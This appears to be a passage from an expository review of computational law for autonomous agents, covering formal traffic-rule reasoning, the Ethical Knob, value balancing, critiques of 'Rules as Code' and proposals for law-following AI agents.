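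The third example adds new evidence. Lisa says she tried to brake, and a mechanic reports that the new ambulance's brakes are faulty. The manufacturer now has the burden of proving that the ambulance had no defect when it was delivered. Its production manager says the ambulance passed its tests, but there is no documentation. The engine withdraws its finding against Lisa and holds the manufacturer responsible.

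Lisa escapes responsibility because one rule treats a driver as careful if she tried to brake and the vehicle was not working, and that rule prevails over the rule that driving fast is careless. The same priority would clear a driver who was certainly speeding, even if the accident would have been less serious at a lower speed. A court might well divide the responsibility instead. The engine cannot detect this problem, but a lawyer who reads the rules and the argument can find the priority and challenge it.

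Calegari and colleagues placed all three examples under the heading of autonomous cars, but the last two concern a human driver and take place after the accident. Only the first produces an answer a car could use to decide what to do. The engine is slow even on small cases, and the researchers acknowledged that it would have to become much more efficient for that purpose. Pisano reused the ambulance scenario in 2024.

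### Checking manoeuvres against Queensland's rules

Outside CompuLaw, researchers in Australia built a system that checks an automated vehicle's manoeuvres against Queensland's traffic rules, focusing on overtaking. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2022) pointed out that these rules contain vague expressions, such as "clear view" and "safely overtake", which a vehicle can hardly follow without further interpretation. Exceptions to the rules are also difficult for the vehicle to handle.

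The team first identifies the rules and expressions that need interpretation, then writes the rules in defeasible deontic logic, the family of logics that Governatori and Rotolo use for chains of obligations. The checker combines these rules with information about the vehicle's behaviour and surroundings to determine whether the manoeuvre complies. An exception can override the general rule directly, whereas in *Mind the Gaps* the monitor first records a potential violation and the validator then looks for a permission.

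The team ran 40 experiments on eight realistic traffic scenarios and judged the results promising. This test is broader than the one with two vehicles at a red light, though eight scenarios cover only a small part of what happens on the road. The checker also has an easier task than an artificial legal agent, because it assesses a manoeuvre but does not have to choose one. A car could submit a planned manoeuvre to such a checker before carrying it out, but it would need the result before the traffic changed.

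### Learned behaviour

CompuLaw's researchers also studied vehicles that learn how to act instead of following written rules. The work concerned unavoidable accidents, in which every available action endangers someone. In slides titled *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor describe a control they had proposed in 2017. It lets the passenger choose in advance whether the car should favour the passenger, other people or neither.

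The law is part of the reason for giving passengers this choice. A human driver who stays on course to save their own life may be able to plead a state of necessity, which excuses some harm people do to escape serious danger. Contissa and colleagues argued that a manufacturer cannot always rely on this defence, and they doubted that any legal system would accept a car programmed to kill several pedestrians to save one passenger. They left open whether passengers who chose a selfish setting should escape liability.

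A later version of the control is a continuous scale. Let w be the weight of the passenger's life and 1 − w the weight of another person's life. Let p be the probability that swerving kills the passenger, and q the probability that staying on course kills the other person. The car swerves if

w × p < (1 − w) × q.

In the researchers' example, w is 0.6, p is 0.5 and q is 0.9. The expected loss is 0.30 from swerving and 0.36 from staying on course, so the car swerves. If the passenger raised w to 0.7, the losses would be 0.35 and 0.27, and the car would stay on course. With these probabilities, the decision changes when w is about 0.64.

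In *A genetic approach to the Ethical Knob*, Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues (2020) had the car learn the setting from simulated collisions. They aimed to balance the passengers' ethical preferences against society's values. They used neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights, and searched for good weights with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with many candidates, keeps those that score best, and combines and varies them to produce the next generation.

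According to student notes on a lecture about the study, cartabinaria's *Lesson 5_Ethical_Knob*, each network represents one vehicle and behaves randomly at first. It takes into account the number of pedestrians, how badly each party may be hurt, and the moral attitude the passenger has selected. A vehicle gains reward if it swerves where the average vehicle would stay on course, and loses reward if it stays on course where the average vehicle would swerve.

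Contissa and colleagues report preliminary results from a separate simulation of 1,000 vehicles over 1,000 generations. They varied the cost attached to individual choices, such as a fine or a higher insurance premium. The population became altruistic when the cost was high and quickly became selfish when it was low. The vehicles' ethics therefore depended heavily on a cost that the designers chose, and the simulation cannot determine what that cost should be.

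A learned setting can respond to combinations of risks that nobody has listed in a rule, but a written rule is easier to change. If a legislature changes the law on red lights, a programmer can edit the corresponding line of Logical English and read the result. To change a learned trade-off, the designers would have to adjust the reward, run the search again and test how the new vehicles behave.

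Agents can also combine learned behaviour with written norms. Neufeld, Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori developed a "normative supervisor" for agents that learn by trial and error to maximise a reward. Before each move, the supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic to work out which actions comply with the norms. The agent then takes the compliant action that its training rates highest. If no action complies, the supervisor looks for the least serious violation. The researchers demonstrated it on a "vegan" version of the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player must not eat the ghosts even though eating them earns points.

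The supervisor is closer to blocking than to the autonomy that Calegari, Omicini and Sartor wanted, because the agent never weighs the norms itself. A programmer can change the norms without retraining the agent, but a supervisor that checks one move at a time may let the agent reach a position where every move violates a norm. Neufeld and Ciabattoni later built the norms into the training, so the agent loses reward for violations and can learn to avoid such positions.

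## Which parts of law resist being written as rules for machines?

The agents described so far start from rules that a person has already written and facts that a person or a sensor has already classified. Much of the difficulty of law lies in writing those rules and classifying those facts. A driver who must wait for a "safe gap" has to decide how large a gap is safe, because the rule doesn't define it. Legal theorists call a term open-textured when its meaning is clear in ordinary cases but unsettled in borderline ones.

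### Traffic law as a favourable case

In a 2017 case study, before he worked with CompuLaw, Henry Prakken examined how an autonomous vehicle could conform to Dutch traffic law. Galileo Sartor and colleagues cite the study in *Mind the Gaps*. Prakken found most of this law well suited to formal rules. It is short, changes rarely, and consists mainly of concrete duties, because road users have to coordinate quickly. It also includes priorities for most conflicts. For example, temporary signs prevail over permanent ones, and a police officer's instructions prevail over both signs and rules. Prakken concluded that existing logics, including the one he built with Giovanni Sartor in 1997, can handle such rules.

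A few general clauses are hard to write as rules for machines. Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act, for example, forbids road users to endanger or impede traffic. It covers dangerous driving that no specific rule mentions, and it overrides the specific rules when following them would be dangerous. A programmer cannot list these exceptions in advance because they include anything that turns out to be dangerous.

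Prakken gave the example of a Google car that police stopped in California. Google had capped its cars at 25 miles per hour for safety on roads where the limit was 35, and this one was doing 24 with a long queue behind it. The police held that it had broken a state rule against driving so slowly as to impede traffic. Google had replaced a vague duty of safety with a precise speed cap, and by keeping to the cap the car breached a different duty.

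Liability law places further demands on drivers. Under Dutch law, the owner of a motor vehicle that injures a pedestrian or cyclist is liable unless the owner proves force majeure, and the courts rarely accept that defence. Prakken inferred an unwritten instruction to drivers to do everything reasonable to avoid collisions and to expect other people to make mistakes. The judgments depend heavily on the details of each accident and yield few general rules. He doubted that machine learning could extract such rules, because it would need many consistent decisions and a stable set of relevant factors.

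Breaking a traffic rule is sometimes lawful. A Dutch driver may carefully pass a red light to get a wounded person to hospital, because a general principle allows a breach that is necessary to protect a legitimate interest. Other breaches are illegal but socially acceptable, such as slightly exceeding the speed limit when all the surrounding traffic does. Prakken therefore wanted legal rules to guide a car without being the only influence on it. A programmer who thinks of the hospital exception can include it in a defeasible rule, but the logic cannot supply an exception that nobody wrote down.

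Prakken suggested that manufacturers and governments, perhaps with insurers, could agree on standards that keep a car within the law without fully defining the law's vague terms. For example, a standard might let a car overtake only with a certain length of clear road ahead, so that nobody has to settle what "safely" means in every case. The standard would still need a link to the statute, so that engineers know what to revise when the law changes. He thought engineers need a formal version of traffic law for this purpose even if the car learns to drive from examples and never uses a rule.

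He also questioned whether a car has much use for argumentation. In court, two sides dispute what happened and a judge has to justify the outcome, whereas a car has no opponent and is deciding what to do next. If something goes wrong, a log of the car's internal actions may be enough to explain it. This counts against the plan of Calegari, Omicini and Sartor to have cars exchange arguments on the road. It counts less against using arguments to test a design beforehand or to assign responsibility after an accident, as two of the three ambulance examples in Arg2P do.

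### Two readings of one word

Courts deal with open texture by hearing arguments about interpretation. Pisano extended ASPIC+, the framework behind Arg2P, to represent these arguments. In one example, a British company unfairly dismisses Nino, a software engineer who complained about unpaid overtime. Under section 123(1) of the Employment Rights Act 1996, the tribunal must set compensation with regard to "the loss sustained by the complainant".

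The company reads "loss" in its ordinary sense of financial loss, so it has no duty to pay for anything else. Nino relies on the purpose of the provision and includes moral harm, which would oblige the company to pay for that as well. In simplified form, the rules are:

- p: unfairly dismissed, loss ⇒ right to compensation
- i1 (literal reading): financial loss ⇒ loss
- i2 (purposive reading): moral harm ⇒ loss

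In this framework, a rule has no effect until an argument establishes that it is valid. Both i1 and i2 have such an argument, since each interprets p. Another rule makes different interpretations of the same provision incompatible, so the two arguments attack each other. If there is no reason to prefer either argument, both are undecided (UND), and so is the right to compensation.

Another rule gives purposive readings priority over literal ones, but it has no effect until the program has the information that i1 is literal and i2 is purposive. When Pisano adds this information, the argument for i2 becomes IN, the argument for i1 becomes OUT, and Nino has a right to compensation. As in Prakken and Sartor's 1997 system, the other side can also attack the priority.

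Pisano took the result to mean that Nino can recover all his losses, but the rules don't quite support this. Once i1 is OUT, no rule classifies financial loss as a loss, so Nino's right rests on moral harm alone. A colleague who had lost only wages would get nothing under the supposedly more generous reading. The parties agree that financial loss counts and disagree only about moral harm. A better translation would classify financial loss as a loss under both readings and add a rule excluding moral harm under the literal one. The fix is simple, but a program could not have found the mistake without information about what the parties disputed.

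The preference for purposive readings is also contestable. In 2004, the House of Lords decided the actual question the other way and limited compensation under this section to financial loss.

In another of Pisano's examples, a judicial precedent treats breastfeeding as indecent exposure, and a later decision overrules it. The old interpretation remains in the rule base, but the later decision defeats the argument that the interpretation is valid, so the program finds no violation. A programmer can therefore add a new judgment without searching for every rule it affects, but someone still has to recognise which interpretation it overrules.

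Pisano's framework leaves lawyers to notice the ambiguity, propose the readings and give reasons for preferring one, then works out what follows from those choices. The version of Arg2P in the thesis could not yet run this general form of argument about rules and preferences, and Pisano left implementing it to future work.

### Weighing values

A preference for one reading of a rule often depends on the values at stake. In *A dynamic model for balancing values*, Maranhão, de Souza and Sartor (2021) proposed a way to calculate such preferences. Each value has a weight, and an action's impact on it can be strengthened or weakened by factors in the situation. The model adds up the weighted impacts to derive whether the action is prohibited or permitted.

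The hospital case can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose that road safety has a weight of 3 and the passenger's health a weight of 2. Passing the red light has an impact of −2 on safety and +2 on health. The total is

3 × (−2) + 2 × 2 = −2,

so the car must stop. If the injury is life-threatening and this doubles the benefit to health, the total becomes −6 + 8 = 2, and the car may proceed. If pedestrians are also crossing and this doubles the danger, the total is −12 + 8 = −4, and the car must stop again.

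Maranhão and colleagues also defined eight operations that change the outcome by adding or removing factors or values. These could represent a change in the law, such as a court ruling that a certain factor is irrelevant. The arithmetic is easy to check, but as with the Ethical Knob, the result depends on weights that are hard to check. In the second case above, raising the weight of safety from 3 to 5 would turn the permission back into a prohibition.

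In a related paper, *Interpretive normative systems*, Maranhão and Sartor (2021) applied balancing to the relation between law and morality. They combined rules about concepts, rules about duties and rules derived from values, using input/output logic, which treats a set of norms as a device that takes in facts and returns obligations. They then formalised three versions of a principle from Gustav Radbruch, a German legal philosopher who argued after the Nazi period that extremely unjust law is not valid law. As they formalised it, a legal obligation holds unless it reaches a certain degree of immorality.

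The paper defines eight ways to derive obligations, one for each of eight theories about how law and morality relate. A legal philosopher can use them to compare the theories precisely. A designer who gave this logic to an artificial legal agent would have to choose one theory and say how immoral a law must be before the agent may disregard it, though philosophers of law have not agreed on either point.

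Researchers outside CompuLaw face the same question about numbers. *Tipping the Scales* (Araszkiewicz, Zurek and colleagues, 2025) models a dispute over a 2016 ban on heating with coal and wood in Kraków. Opponents argued that the ban violated the constitutional principles of private property and equal rights, while the regional parliament defended it on health and environmental grounds. The courts upheld the ban.

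In their model, a principle consists of the circumstances in which it applies and a minimum level, between 0 and 1, to which a decision must satisfy a value. The program finds the principles that apply, tests each possible decision against the minimum levels, and looks for the decision with the best overall balance. Unlike a simple weighted sum, the minimum levels protect the core of each value, so a large gain in health could not justify abolishing private property.

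Araszkiewicz and colleagues acknowledged that statutes contain no such numbers and that lawyers don't use them in judgments. They suggested that experts could set the levels in advance or estimate them from past decisions. Either method produces a figure that looks more exact than the judgment behind it, but an opponent can see the figure and dispute it.

### Who fixes the interpretation?

Even a translation that lawyers find accurate may be objectionable because of who made it and what it replaced. Mireille Hildebrandt, the legal scholar who led COHUBICOL, has developed this criticism most fully. Her argument begins with how law came to protect people against governments. McBride and Diver (2024), in *Research Study on Computational Law*, explain that written law separates the people who make a norm from those who read it, often by great distances and many years. Readers must therefore interpret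 the text, and they disagree. Institutions develop to hear both sides and settle the disagreement, and in time governments become subject to these institutions too.

On this view, people can contest the law partly because it is written in natural language, so a ministry that publishes a statute cannot control how a court will read it. If the ministry publishes a program instead, it applies its own reading to everyone as soon as the program runs, before anyone can object.

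COHUBICOL describes three consequences. The people who write the code settle questions of interpretation that natural language left open. People affected by a decision may struggle to contest it, especially if they cannot tell how the program's logic relates to its legal justification. If an appeal is slow, expensive or restricted to certain objections, they may be unable to resist the decision at all, in which case law becomes mere administration.

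The project distinguishes "legal by design", which means trying to solve legal problems by technical means, from "legal protection by design", which requires checks and balances in the system's architecture so that people keep the protection of the rule of law. A benefits program that always applies the regulation correctly might count as legal by design, but to provide legal protection by design, it would also need to let claimants see and challenge its interpretation of the regulation.

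COHUBICOL directs these criticisms mainly at "Rules as Code", the drafting or translation of legislation as software, and at decision trees that implement a single reading. They apply less directly to CompuLaw's logic. Unlike a rigid decision tree, Pisano's framework can represent both readings of "loss" and leave the result undecided until someone gives a reason to prefer one, and Arg2P can show a claimant which rule defeated their argument.

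But defeasibility alone doesn't answer the objection. An exception a programmer writes into the rules is still part of the programmer's interpretation. If a claimant has a reading that nobody anticipated, they need a way to add it and an official with the authority to accept it. A formal logic can't provide that official or the money for an appeal. The shared translation in *Mind the Gaps* illustrates the danger, because the validator cannot catch mistakes in it.

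A self-driving car also has to act on one interpretation of a rule, even if its rule base contains several. Human drivers do too, but their interpretations differ and a court can correct them one at a time, whereas a manufacturer builds the same interpretation into every car it sells. CompuLaw aims to let citizens and civil society check AI systems with AI systems of their own, which would help here, provided that those people can see the rules.

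Hildebrandt's argument allows interpretation to be settled eventually. McBride and Diver count the final settlement of disputes among the features of law worth preserving, along with the ability to contest it. A court's reading is as binding as a programmer's, but the court holds a hearing first and gives its reasons publicly. CompuLaw's systems could meet much of the objection if courts made the final decision on what the law means and programmers had to revise the rules to match. If officials came to treat the program's answer as the law, the objection would apply in full, even to the most flexible logic.

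### The labour of translating statutes

Someone also has to write the rules. Sadri translated much of the British Nationality Act by hand, and later researchers have mostly worked the same way. Pisano, for example, used Prolog versions of one EU directive and the Polish law implementing it to check whether the law conforms to the directive. Translating all the legislation a company must follow would be an enormous task, and each amendment would add to it.

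Members of the Bologna group have therefore tried to automate the first step. In *Lost in EU Regulation?*, Dal Pont, Galli and colleagues (2025) developed and evaluated a pipeline that combines older text-processing techniques with large language models to find obligations in legislation and put them into a structured form. They applied it to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act (which governs online platforms) and the AI Act. They intended the work to help organisations, lawyers and policymakers navigate these regulations and to support automated compliance tools.

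In a follow-up focused on the AI Act, *Approaching the AI Act... with AI*, the same four researchers (Galli, Dal Pont and colleagues, 2026) used language models and knowledge graphs, which store information as a network of linked items. Such a graph can link an obligation to the party that bears it, so a company could look up its duties without reading the whole Act. The Act's abstract terms and overlapping requirements make these duties difficult to find by hand.

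To use a structured obligation as a rule, the Arg2P engine also needs the conditions under which the obligation applies, its exceptions, and its priority over other rules. These may appear in different articles or in another statute. Galli and colleagues expected that integrating formal ontologies, which define legal concepts and the relations between them, would allow more advanced representations of obligations, but they left this to future research.

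The consequences of an error also depend on how the extracted rules are used. A lawyer searching for a company's duties can compare each result with the article it came from. If an agent applies the results directly, a missed exception will make it refuse lawful actions, and a missed obligation will let it break the law. Automatic extraction therefore moves the lawyer's work from writing rules to checking them, which saves time only if checking is faster. Omissions are harder to spot than wrong entries because the lawyer has to search the statute for what is missing.

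Extracting rules doesn't resolve their open texture either. A pipeline can correctly record that the GDPR requires a company to take "appropriate" measures to protect personal data, without establishing which measures are appropriate.

### Agents that read the law themselves

Agents built on language models may not need statutes rewritten as rules for machines, because they can read the originals. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues drew on this ability in their 2025 proposal for "law-following AI", which argued that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should comply rigorously with a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. An agent would be loyal to the person or organisation it works for, but would refuse to break the law on their behalf.

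The proposal would also change the law to impose duties directly on AI agents. Legal duties now fall on people and organisations. O'Keefe and colleagues compared the change to earlier ones, such as the invention of the corporation as a legal person.

They criticised earlier scholarship for assuming that engineers would have to translate a few legal constraints into a formal language and hard-code them. Language models can already reason in ordinary language about laws, including vague ones, which seriously challenges CompuLaw's approach. Given section 123(1) and the facts of Nino's case, such a model can propose both readings of "loss" and arguments for each, while Pisano had to write the readings and arguments by hand. It can also consider an exception that no programmer foresaw.

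Explicit rules would still add a check that does not depend on the agent's own judgement. A language model may answer the same legal question differently when someone rephrases it, while an engine such as Arg2P always gives the same result from the same facts and rules. A separate program could test each planned action against written rules and block those that clearly violate them, as the normative supervisor does in Pac-Man. This would also help if the agent understood the law but was not inclined to obey.

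The check is only as good as the description of the facts. If a rule prohibits "deceptive" advertising, something must first decide whether a particular advertisement is deceptive. If the language model decides, its mistakes and biases enter the formal reasoning, and the proof may look more reliable than it is. COHUBICOL warns about such hybrid systems because a person contesting a decision must challenge a machine-learning result as well as a rule.

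Law-following AI answers part of Hildebrandt's objection by keeping the natural-language statute as the authority. But the statute is then interpreted by a model whose reasoning is hard to inspect, whereas people can at least read and dispute a formal rule. Formal rules seem most useful for duties with clear conditions and known priorities, such as stopping at a red light or refunding a customer within a deadline. A duty to drive "safely" or treat someone "fairly" requires judgement that the rules don't contain, and the person affected needs a way to challenge that judgement.
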